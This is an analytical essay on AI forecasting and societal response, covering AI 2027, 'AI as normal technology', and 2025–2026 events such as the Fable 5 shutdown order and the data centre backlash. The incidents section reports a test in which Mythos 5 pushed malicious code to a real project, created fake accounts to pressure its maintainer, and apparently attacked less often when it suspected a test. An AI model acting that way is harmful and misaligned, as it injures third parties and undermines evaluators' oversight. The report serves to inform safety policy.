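A bumpier path is not necessarily safer. The reviewer expects less public alarm than *AI 2027* depicts, and finds its race ending the only realistic one. In the story, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, but the reviewer points out that the vast majority still don't take it seriously. The reviewer predicts that warning signs will be so ambiguous that leaders learn to ignore them. AI companies will also be more popular than OpenBrain is in the story, the reviewer predicts, partly because many people will regard an AI as a friend or romantic partner.

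Delay helps only if somebody uses the time. A blockade of Taiwan would reduce the supply of chips without making any lab more careful, and the fear it caused could intensify the race. Still, the reviewer considers a long delay valuable and thinks humanity would probably be safe if it reached 2050 without handing control to AI.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, propose a different default. In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published in the same month as *AI 2027*, they treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity. They argue there, and again in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that a new capability affects society only after companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to influence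 the outcome. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan estimates that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

The path Narayanan and Kapoor expect therefore includes regulation and caution. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Safety was a major reason, because people find it hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in practice. One tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Medical regulators and the European Union's AI Act slow such uses further.

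The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption, not the most careful ones. While hospitals hesitated, doctors began consulting ChatGPT on their own, and one study found that 76% of them used it for clinical decisions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The adopters that matter most in *AI 2027* are the AI companies, the government and the military. Regulators do little to stop the companies from using their own models, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

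The two sides are partly measuring different things. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. For forecasting wages or economic growth, the hours are the relevant figure, and they suggest slow change. But an AI company that automates its own research could cause an intelligence explosion even if no other business used AI.

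Narayanan and Kapoor answer this danger separately. They think self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the laboratory and an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Evidence about laws and protests cannot settle whether this is true, but if it is, the race in *AI 2027* fails even without a political response.

In a 2026 follow-up essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that slow adoption does not restrain attackers. A criminal can use a new model at once, while a hospital needs years to reorganise. Against misuse, they rely instead on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover. They propose better digital defences for schools and power grids, rewards for experts who report security flaws, and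 stricter screening of orders for synthetic biological material.

All of this requires public money and new policy, and they find that governments have done too little. They write that they "don't think the AI transition will be smooth by default", so it is a mistake to cite them as showing that society will cope without further action. Their default is partly what they think is most likely and partly what they recommend, or "as much a prescription as a prediction", as they put it in the guide. They also predict that governments that neglect resilience may later be forced into harsher measures, such as restricting which models companies can release, which would be a large societal response but not one they would welcome.

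Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write dated scenarios because they think human and political choices could lead to radically different futures. This is consistent with their theory, but it makes their default harder to test than *AI 2027*. They also say a new breakthrough in capabilities should not count against their view, because they never predicted that capabilities would stall. The fairest tests of their view would be how quickly organisations change and whether self-improving AI runs into the obstacles they expect.

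In November 2025 they published a joint statement in Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of the AI Futures Project, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. All five agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade, but they mainly disagree about whether it will. Both sides expected AI to make no independent scientific discoveries by early 2029, but the mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026 have already contradicted that forecast.

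In the statement, all five also call for independent audits, whistleblower protections, more technical expertise in government, and government monitoring for a secret intelligence explosion. The last request is a significant concession for Narayanan and Kapoor. Institutions can't adapt to progress they don't know about, so even a normal technology needs rules that make its progress visible.

### Reactions that come too late

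The best general reply to these critics is that people will react, but probably too late. In a fast scenario, the public has only months between the first clear warning and the loss of control. In a gradual one, it has years, but its power to strike, protest or withhold taxes shrinks as AI takes over more work.

The need for preparation makes the timing even harder. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project gives an example from its own scenario drafting. Its members wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. They realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet, so they added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story. Public anger could force two presidents to negotiate within weeks, but the inspection equipment would not be ready unless work on it had already begun.

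This reply is weaker if people act on forecasts and early incidents, as Jedlička expects and as some legislators and voters had begun to do by 2026. But a law passed before the danger is obvious is likely to be a compromise with those who doubt it, and it may be too weak for what follows.

### Is the world in equilibrium?

Rivalry is the other reason to doubt that reactions will work. To keep wishful thinking out of a scenario, the AI Futures Project recommends asking "Is the world in equilibrium?" In an equilibrium, every actor does what best serves its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. If a scenario includes a treaty that limits AI, and one of the countries would gain by cheating, the author has to explain why it doesn't, for example because inspectors would catch it.

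The test applies equally to pessimistic stories. If most voters dislike AI and no candidate campaigns against it, some politician is missing an opportunity. In *AI 2027*, no law slows the unpopular OpenBrain, but Kokotajlo and colleagues give reasons, such as rivalry with China and a slow Congress. The scenario therefore formally passes the test, though a reader may doubt that these obstacles would hold off an angry electorate for long.

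Nor does following incentives always lead to a race. Suppose two countries can each race or hold back, and score the results with invented numbers. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. A country that holds back while the other races gets 0. The outcome then depends on what a country gets by racing alone:

| Score for racing alone | Best choice if the other holds back | Best choice if the other races | Equilibria |
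|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (winning is a great prize) | Race | Race | Both race |
| 2 (the winner may lose control of its own AI) | Hold back | Race | Both race, or both hold back |

In the first case, restraint collapses unless somebody punishes cheating. In the second, restraint can last if each country trusts or can verify that the other is also holding back. The two cases differ only in how attractive victory looks to each country's leaders. Incidents or public warnings might convince leaders that they couldn't control a superintelligence, which would move them from the first case to the second. Incentives therefore depend partly on the beliefs that Jedlička wants scenarios to include.

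The test assumes that leaders pursue their interests. A reader commenting on the project's article argued that this assumption fails for President Trump, whose tariffs and chip export policies seemed to follow ego or whim. The reader guessed that a televised insult from Xi Jinping about American AI would change US policy without any change in either country's interests. The MIRI reviewer likewise calls Trump "wildly unpredictable" and finds the President in *AI 2027*, who defers to his advisers and protects a profitable industry, too sane.

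The AI Futures Project acknowledges in a footnote that actors may fail to serve their own interests, for instance through ignorance or poor coordination, and asks authors to state the reason. This works for mistakes with a cause an author can describe, but not for whims, which nobody can derive from the situation.

The unpredictability of leaders doesn't clearly support either side. An impulsive president could shut down a laboratory after one frightening briefing, or tear up a treaty after one insult. A forecaster should therefore give some probability, in both directions, to decisions that leaders' interests don't explain. A plan has to meet a stricter standard, because it must survive the bad decisions as well as benefit from the good ones. The project also suggests asking "what if?" questions, such as what would happen if a chief executive secretly wanted to be a dictator. Such questions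 suit this problem better than the equilibrium test does. The project's Plan A assumes that American leaders choose well, so the first question should be what happens to the agreement with China if a later president does not.

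## What governments, voters and AI companies did in 2025 and 2026

By December 2026, all four kinds of societal response had occurred in the United States. The government forced Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, to switch off its best models. Voters rejected data centres in dozens of places, a run of computer failures led to hearings in Congress, and Anthropic held back a model it considered dangerous. A no-intervention scenario therefore misdescribes American politics in this period. It may also misdescribe the technology, depending on whether the responses were binding, how long they lasted, and whether they slowed the most advanced research.

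### New rules, few of them binding

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked a Biden-era requirement for developers of powerful AI models. On 2 June 2026, he signed an order that PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes as a voluntary scheme structured much like the old requirement.

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order bars using this part as authority for compulsory licensing. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence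 Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Even a company that takes part therefore waits a month at most, during which it can prepare its launch.

The binding rules came from the states. According to the law firm Pillsbury, New York and California passed a series of laws on frontier models. At the federal level, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and members of both parties in Congress circulated a draft bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws. Updating a current-policy scenario first written under Biden would now mean removing a mandatory federal rule, adding several state rules, and judging whether the state rules will last.

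The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI earlier than they do in *AI 2027*, but neither has publicly accepted a limit on its own companies. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported that month. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards.

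### The order that switched off Fable 5

The strongest government action of the period came ten days after the voluntary order. On 9 June, Anthropic had publicly released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards, particularly against use for hacking.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes what happened next, based on unnamed sources. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that it had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). At least five other companies also contacted officials. The next morning, the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes, according to a source at the company.

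That afternoon the government issued an export control directive barring every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers, and by about 10 p.m. Fable's users had lost access.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard across the industry would halt almost all new releases. Katie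 Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the model only what ordinary defenders would ask.

A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor makes a better argument for the government in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026). He points out that in April Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous for public release. If that was true, and if people eventually break every safeguard, Fable could be dangerous too. He also allows that Anthropic may have exaggerated the danger, or that the order may have been retribution for the company's dispute with the Pentagon. By 12 June the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, so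 outsiders had little basis for choosing between these explanations.

The ban lasted 18 days. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that everyone could use Fable again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that this restored the situation from before the order, except that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release to test for weaknesses, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

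That promise may matter more than the 18 days. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would now have to go through the administration, and another person called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". The president had declined to create such a regime in writing ten days earlier. Because the review has no basis in statute, a later official could drop it without a vote. Companies comply because they have seen what can happen to a competitor.

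Critics objected more to the method than to the idea of intervention. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI calls the process "very ad hoc". Helen Toner, who heads a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, wants a technically capable agency to assess each company's strongest models every quarter, released or not. She argues that companies will always rush a check that must be completed before a launch. Her proposal also covers the danger from unreleased models, which the June order barely addressed. In *AI 2027*, the company does the most harm with unreleased models it uses internally.

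### The backlash against data centres

Public opposition focused on data centres, which neighbours can see and many people blame for higher electricity bills. In a September 2025 poll, only 44% of Americans said they would welcome one nearby. After the November elections, Fortune (2025) reported that the issue appeared to have resonated with voters, though no exit polls could confirm it.

Politicians of both parties changed position during 2026. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had boasted in 2025 of a $20 billion Amazon project. In August 2026 he signed an order imposing strict new requirements on developers, while his Republican opponent campaigned to halt them altogether (VandeHei and Allen, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). But Governor Janet Mills of Maine vetoed a statewide moratorium. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, found that communities across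 the country were turning to local ballot measures as an alternative.

Texas matters most because the research firm SemiAnalysis expects it to account for 41% of new American data centre capacity in 2028. On 3 August its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, halted approvals until regulators had audited every data centre seeking to connect to the state's grid. ABC13 Houston's *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026) reported that it was unclear how long the audit would take. The halt could delay about 300 large projects but does not cover many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). In September Abbott extended it to environmental permits, which Cobler's *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (2026) describes as the latest in a series of escalating steps before the November election.

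### What voters decided in November 2026

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. They approved 27 measures against data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They defeated 13 in favour of data centres, four of which would have rezoned land in one Ohio town. This breakdown comes from *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopaedia of elections.

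Nine of the 40 results have no legal force because the measures only expressed support or opposition. The measures also aren't a random sample of the country, since such questions usually reach the ballot where a project has already caused a dispute. Still, a record of 40 to 1 is hard to explain if only a vocal minority in those places was opposed.

Abbott lost the Texas governor's race to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised to keep the moratorium until the legislature passes a law on water, electricity, air and property rights. The legislative session ends in mid-2027. Democrats also won the governorships of Ohio, Georgia and Arizona, the next three states for new capacity, and the winners in Ohio and Georgia favour restrictions. *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake* (Curi, 2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of the capacity planned for 2028 could face delays. Most of the data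 centres due in 2027 are already under construction.

### How commentators read the results

The "earthquake" in Curi's title is a quote from Brad Carson, who co-founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation. He said voters wanted rules for both AI and data centres. Minevich (2026) predicts in *What the midterm results actually mean for the future of AI* a slowdown in AI, at least for now, and a wave of regulation from the new Congress. Krueger (2026) goes further in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* and argues that voters want a pause on AI development itself. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded a nonprofit that warns of AI's dangers, advocates an indefinite international moratorium.

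None of the local measures were about AI development. A resident who votes against a data centre because of its water use may be happy for a company to build it in another state. The national polls Krueger cites, some of which found majorities for a pause, support him better, but their results are independent of the local votes.

The effect on the national result is also uncertain. Mathis (2026), in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, reports that 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI data centres a "major" factor in their vote for Congress. But voters can name several major factors, and Curi writes that for many Americans the election was mainly about the cost of living. Democrats gained a net 262 state legislative seats, so some of their candidates for governor would probably have won without the data centre issue. In Texas, both candidates supported some form of halt, so the race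 is a poor test of whether voters prefer a halt to none. In New Hampshire, the Republican governor Kelly Ayotte called for a moratorium and was re-elected. California's voters appeared to have rejected a tax on billionaires that the state's technology leaders opposed, so anger at data centres did not seem to extend to every measure aimed at the industry's wealth.

Politico, which Mathis quotes, is more modest. It considers the results "unlikely" to stop the spread of data centres but expects them to raise costs, and says companies may move to states with fewer restrictions. This assessment fits the evidence best. Bans in individual towns mainly change where companies build, but a long halt in Texas and similar policies in Ohio and Georgia could reduce how much they build overall.

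The results quickly affected other politicians. On 11 November Josh Hawley of Missouri became the most senior Republican to back a nationwide moratorium on data centres. Two bills already before Congress, one from Ro Khanna and one from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would prohibit AI that improves itself. The president can veto either bill if Congress passes it.

### Two incidents and what followed

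In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without its hacking safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that, in replays of the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may disappear outside a test.

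This was close to the kind of warning that scenario writers imagine, because a leading model attacked real people's work without being asked to. The public response was technical, consisting of an investigation by the institute and Anthropic's own assessment, published in October, which called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The incident does not show that the government's order of 12 June was justified, because that order concerned customers who might get past Fable's safeguards, whereas in July the testers had switched the safeguards off themselves.

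The outages of November 2026 drew far more attention and had less to do with AI. Microsoft's email and office services failed worldwide. On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted commercial air traffic nationwide for over four hours, and airlines cancelled about 12,000 flights. The following Monday, customers of several of the largest American banks reported failures. Edwards writes in *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Fox News that an expert had suggested "super intelligence" as a cause.

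The administration soon backed away from the idea of an attack. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) reported no sign of a coordinated cyberattack or of involvement by a foreign state or any malicious actor. A different link to AI has more support. Models had found so many security flaws that organisations were rushing to install fixes, some of which broke old systems. Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026) relays this explanation from a newspaper report based on people at banks and the NSA, whose internal network had also failed. Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) also attributes some of the failures to such fixes. By 24 November US officials were giving the same explanation, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

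The explanation does not cover the grounded flights, which were the most disruptive of the failures. On 1 December, FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress that a technician in Arkansas had forced through the installation of a new router on a flawed fibre optic line. The router flooded the network with messages, and radar and communications became unreliable at 17 control centres. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) adds that the contractor, L3Harris, blamed two incompatible types of router. Neither explanation involves AI.

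Some officials blamed AI for the outage for a few days, but the political response addressed the diagnosed problem, old equipment. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, asked Congress to give the FAA $50 billion for newer equipment, almost twice what he had wanted before. His request would not restrain any AI company. A scenario in which a major outage leads to AI regulation should therefore explain why officials blame AI and choose regulation as the remedy.

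### What the companies held back

Anthropic released Mythos only to a selected group of users in early April 2026, warning of severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security if it released the model to everyone. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research, whereas Anthropic gave outsiders access from the start and released a version with safeguards to the public about two months later. The delay gave defenders time to fix their software but did not commit Anthropic to training its next model more slowly.

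In February, however, the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that the organisers of a November statement from the Center for AI Safety held this decision against it. In June the company also resisted the administration's requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Lab restraint in 2026 therefore mostly meant limiting who could use a model and for what. Anthropic, for example, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove recounts that the Department of Defense responded by designating the company a "supply-chain risk".

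Company leaders also spoke in favour of slowing down. Albergotti writes that Anthropic called for a pause in a blog post shortly before the June order. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the same month that the government should be able to block or reverse a release when outside tests reveal unacceptable risks. Amodei later asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work did not need to wait for an exemption. The Associated Press reported that subscribers to several chatbots sued four AI companies in September, alleging that public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

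These statements are consistent with the companies' claim that none of them can safely slow down alone. But the companies also risk little by making them as long as no government acts on them. Anthropic's reaction to the June order is a partial test of whether the companies mean what they say, because Anthropic had asked for a power to block releases and then objected when the government used one. The objection was reasonable, since Anthropic had asked for a transparent process based on technical facts. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which would have given it commercial reasons to object to almost any ban.

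### Whether frontier progress slowed

| Response | Whom it bound | Duration | Effect on frontier research by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pre-release review | Nobody | From June 2026 | None visible |
| Order of 12 June | Anthropic | 18 days | Small. Foreign staff fell under the ban, but training could continue |
| US–China talks | Nobody | Continuing | None visible |
| Texas halt | Developers of about 300 large projects | From August 2026, with no fixed end | None yet. It could reduce new capacity in 2028 |
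| Local ballot measures | Developers in the places that voted | From six months to indefinite | None yet. Developers can build elsewhere |
| Reaction to the UK test | Nobody | Investigation published in October | None visible |
| Reaction to the outages | No AI company | Hearings and a funding request | None visible |
| Limited release of Mythos | Anthropic, by its own choice | About two months | It delayed public use, not research |

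METR's measurements show no slowdown in AI progress. On 20 November 2026, it reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models.

At that pace, even a complete stop would have to last a long time to be noticeable. Suppose that the order of 12 June had halted all AI development everywhere for 18 days, or about 0.6 months. The longest task would then be

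27 × 2^(−0.6/3.6) ≈ 24 hours.

The real order applied to one company and did not forbid training, so its effect on this figure must have been much smaller. A one-year halt would prevent more than three doublings and leave the figure below three hours.

METR's trend cannot show what would have happened with no response, and progress might then have been slightly faster. The measurements also come too early to test the largest response, because a data centre that Texas refuses to connect in 2026 would mostly have trained models in 2028 or later. A no-intervention scenario is therefore a good approximation for capability up to the end of 2026, but a much riskier assumption for 2028. An author who keeps it for 2028 should at least explain how companies would replace the delayed capacity.

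### The *AI 2027* forecast about intervention

The AI Futures Project called major government intervention "unlikely" before anyone builds an automated research engineer. METR's figures suggest that nobody had built one by late 2026, at least in public, since the best models still fail half the time on 27-hour tasks. The forecast therefore applies to everything described above, and whether it was right depends on what counts as "major".

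On a loose reading, an intervention is major if a government uses legal force to change what a leading AI company can do with its best model. The order of 12 June easily qualifies. With a few hours' notice, it removed a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. This happened fourteen months before officials in the story become alarmed. So something the project thought unlikely did happen, and that is evidence against the forecast but doesn't refute it. If "unlikely" meant 20%, a rival forecaster who said 50% gave the event two and a half times the probability, which is a reason to trust the rival somewhat more on the next question.

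On a strict reading, a major intervention must stop or substantially slow frontier model development. Nothing in 2025 or 2026 did that, so the forecast has held to date. This reading fits the project's purpose better, because a ban on customer access would not stop a company from using dangerous models internally. It is also more convenient for the project, which published no definition in advance, so nobody can show that it was the intended reading.

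The project's assumption about causes was less accurate than its conclusion. It expected governments to become alarmed once AI was clearly doing most of the research. In June 2026 the trigger was a report about hacking from another company, and in the data centre revolt it was largely electricity, water and land. The backlash also had effects sooner than the project's scenarios expected. In *AI 2027* the protest of late 2026 achieves nothing, and in *Plan A* AI becomes the biggest election issue only in 2028. By November 2026 the governor of the most important state for new data centres had halted approvals and then lost his job to someone who promised to continue the halt. The project's August estimate of how real progress compares with the scenario covers capability but not the political forecast.

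The strict reading could still fail before an automated engineer exists. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and a law like Khanna's or Sanders and Casar's would be a major intervention under any definition, because it would forbid the step the whole scenario depends on.

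## How arguments for urgency use the default

Many people who want governments to restrict advanced AI argue that the default outcome is dangerous. The argument can be good, but its strength depends on what other people would do anyway and how they react to the warning.

### The argument in five steps

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. On the default path, AI development probably ends in disaster.
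2. The default path is what will happen unless we act.
3. Action can change the outcome.
4. Little time remains in which to act.
5. Therefore we should act now.

At the start of their 2025 research agenda, Barnett and Scher write that the default trajectory has "an unacceptably high likelihood of leading to human extinction". They call for research and policy to "course correct" and expect AI smarter than the smartest humans in "the 2020s or 2030s". They conclude that the US national security community and AI governance researchers need to act urgently. In Axios, Thomas Larsen calls the status quo scary and proposes "carefully reasoned interventions" that would spread the development of superintelligence over about a decade instead of a single year.

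The claim that the default ends in disaster combines two steps, and Barnett and Scher use the word "default" for both. Their "default trajectory" is the course of AI development, which they expect to lead to superintelligence. They also call loss of control the "default outcome" of superintelligence built in the near term, citing earlier work for the reasons. A reader can accept that a superintelligence built soon would escape control and still doubt that anyone will build one soon. If each step had a 70% chance, the default path would end in disaster 49% of the time.

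### Who "we" are

The claim that the default will happen "unless we act" means different things depending on who "we" are. If "we" means humanity, the claim is true almost by definition, because the default is the path without a response, but it gives no reason to think that humanity won't respond. If "we" means the people reading the warning, the claim predicts that nobody else will do enough. Events in 2026 count against the strongest form of that prediction. The US government switched off a leading model after another company reported a security problem, and voters rejected data centres, largely over their use of electricity, water and land.

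The main error in arguments for urgency is to switch meanings of "default" partway through, from "disaster is likely if nobody responds" to "disaster is likely". In the invented example with three possible responses, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody responds and 21.5% overall, so an author who reports 50% as the overall chance more than doubles it.

The opposite confusion also occurs. Semafor describes *AI 2027* as a prediction of what will happen "if AI progress continues unchecked", which makes it sound like a no-intervention scenario. But *AI 2027* includes protests, subpoenas and an oversight committee, and forecasts that these would fail.

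Barnett and Scher mostly avoid the main error, because they find an unacceptable risk on "both the current trajectory and some of the most likely variations", including a US national project. But they rate the risks only as low, medium or high and don't say how likely each scenario is, so readers can't work out an overall risk.

### What one campaign achieves

In the three-response example, absent, partial and strong responses have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, with chances of disaster of 50%, 20% and 5%. Suppose a campaign moves 10 points of probability from no response to a strong one. The overall risk becomes

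0.1 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 17%.

The campaign has lowered the risk by 4.5 percentage points, from 21.5% to 17%. A campaigner who compared a world with no response to a world with a strong one would claim a reduction of 45 points, ten times as much. That figure would be right only if the campaign guaranteed a strong response and there would certainly have been no response without it.

The same table shows what other kinds of effort would achieve:

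| What the campaign changes | Reduction in overall risk |
|---|---|
| Moves 10 points from no response to a strong one | 4.5 points |
| Moves 10 points from no response to a partial one | 3 points |
| Moves 10 points from a partial response to a strong one | 1.5 points |
| Improves the partial response, so that disaster follows it 15% of the time instead of 20% | 2.5 points |

When a government will most likely respond partially anyway, improving that response can be worth more than half as much as persuading a government that would have done nothing. A campaigner who assumes the default is no response is likely to overlook this option, because that default includes no law to improve.

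The premise that action can change the outcome also sits awkwardly with deep pessimism about what governments do. The analyst who thinks that responses barely work puts the chance of disaster at 40% even after a strong one, and at 44.5% overall. For that analyst, moving 10 points from no response to a strong one achieves only

0.1 × (50% − 40%) = 1 point.

A forecast in which ordinary regulation fails is more frightening but gives people less reason to campaign. Anyone who makes such a forecast therefore needs to explain why their own proposal would do better. Eli Lifland at least quantifies the difference by giving separate estimates for domestic regulation and a verified slowdown with China.

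### Why a few percentage points can be enough

A reduction of 4.5 points may still justify an enormous effort. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths falls by

0.045 × 8 billion = 360 million.

A campaign a thousand times weaker would still prevent 360,000 expected deaths, more than most public health programmes could prevent. This reasoning largely holds after the baseline is corrected, as long as the campaign pushes in the right direction. If there is a 30% chance that it backfires and moves the same 10 points the other way, the expected gain falls to 0.7 × 4.5 − 0.3 × 4.5 = 1.8 points. At a 50% chance of backfiring, the expected gain is zero. For someone deciding whether to campaign, the risk of backfiring can matter more than the exact size of the benefit.

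Another defence of campaigners is that other people may respond only because somebody warned them, in which case the 21.5% risk already includes the effect of earlier warnings. If a response would have been much less likely without any warnings, and the risk would have been 36.5%, then all the warnings together lowered the risk by 15 percentage points. Someone who doesn't campaign because "governments will respond anyway" is then relying on other campaigners to make that true.

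Some officials have responded directly to warnings. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement in which prominent researchers warned of extinction. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that within two weeks António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed initiatives towards global governance of AI and presented them as a response to the statement. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. But Guterres only made proposals, and reading a scenario doesn't by itself change policy. The strongest American responses of 2026 had more immediate causes, so campaigners deserve only part of the credit for them, and probably little for the votes against data centres.

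### How short the time is

"Little time remains" can mean that disaster is near, or that useful work has to begin soon. The latest start date is the date of the danger minus the time the work takes. If superintelligence arrives in 2035, and a treaty with working inspections takes six years to set up, governments have to begin by 2029. Someone who expects superintelligence a decade later than the AI companies do could still think the work is urgent.

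Very short timelines can weaken the case for slow measures. If superintelligence arrives in 2030, a treaty that needs six years of lead time should have begun in 2024. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations they discuss would not be ready in time to help under the shortest credible timelines, but they still call the possibility of an early arrival "an argument for urgency". This is reasonable for measures that a government can take in weeks, such as ordering a company to stop a training run, but less so for an institution that needs a decade to become competent.

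The forecast dates vary widely. Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of frontier laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. They also cite a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The survey predates most of the progress that has surprised the field, so the later date deserves less weight now. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

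A short deadline also does not determine which action is urgent. Barnett and Scher base their scenario of a race led by the US government on accounts by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. A president who believes that superintelligence is three years away could conclude that the country must stop racing or that it must win. To rule out racing, an advocate must also argue that the winner would probably lose control of the AI.

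### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A warning about AI differs from most scientific predictions because the people it concerns can read it. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton observed that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit, whereas public predictions about society affect what happens next. His main subject was a false belief that leads people to make it true, as in a run on a sound bank. In a footnote he named the counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy" or self-defeating forecast, which changes people's behaviour so that it fails. Most people who warn of an AI disaster hope their warning will fail in this way.

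If every published forecast changes the outcome, it might seem that nobody could ever publish a correct one. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that this does not follow. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out their reasoning. Call the published prediction P, and call the outcome after people have reacted to it R(P). A correct public prediction is a value P* for which

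R(P*) = P*.

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that one exists if R is continuous (the outcome changes without jumps as the prediction changes) and bounded (the outcome stays within fixed limits).

If a forecaster publishes a risk of 0%, the actual risk cannot be lower than the published one, and if the forecaster publishes 100%, it cannot be higher. So if the actual risk never jumps as the published figure rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal at some point.

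Suppose, for example, that a published risk r leads to an actual risk of

0.5 − 0.4r.

If nobody sees any danger, the risk is 50%. A forecaster who publishes 50% causes enough alarm to reduce the actual risk to 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 30%. The forecast then looks exaggerated, although publishing it lowered the risk. If the forecaster corrects it to 30%, people relax and the risk rises to 38%. The only forecast that remains accurate once published is the solution of r = 0.5 − 0.4r, which is 0.5 ÷ 1.4, or about 36%.

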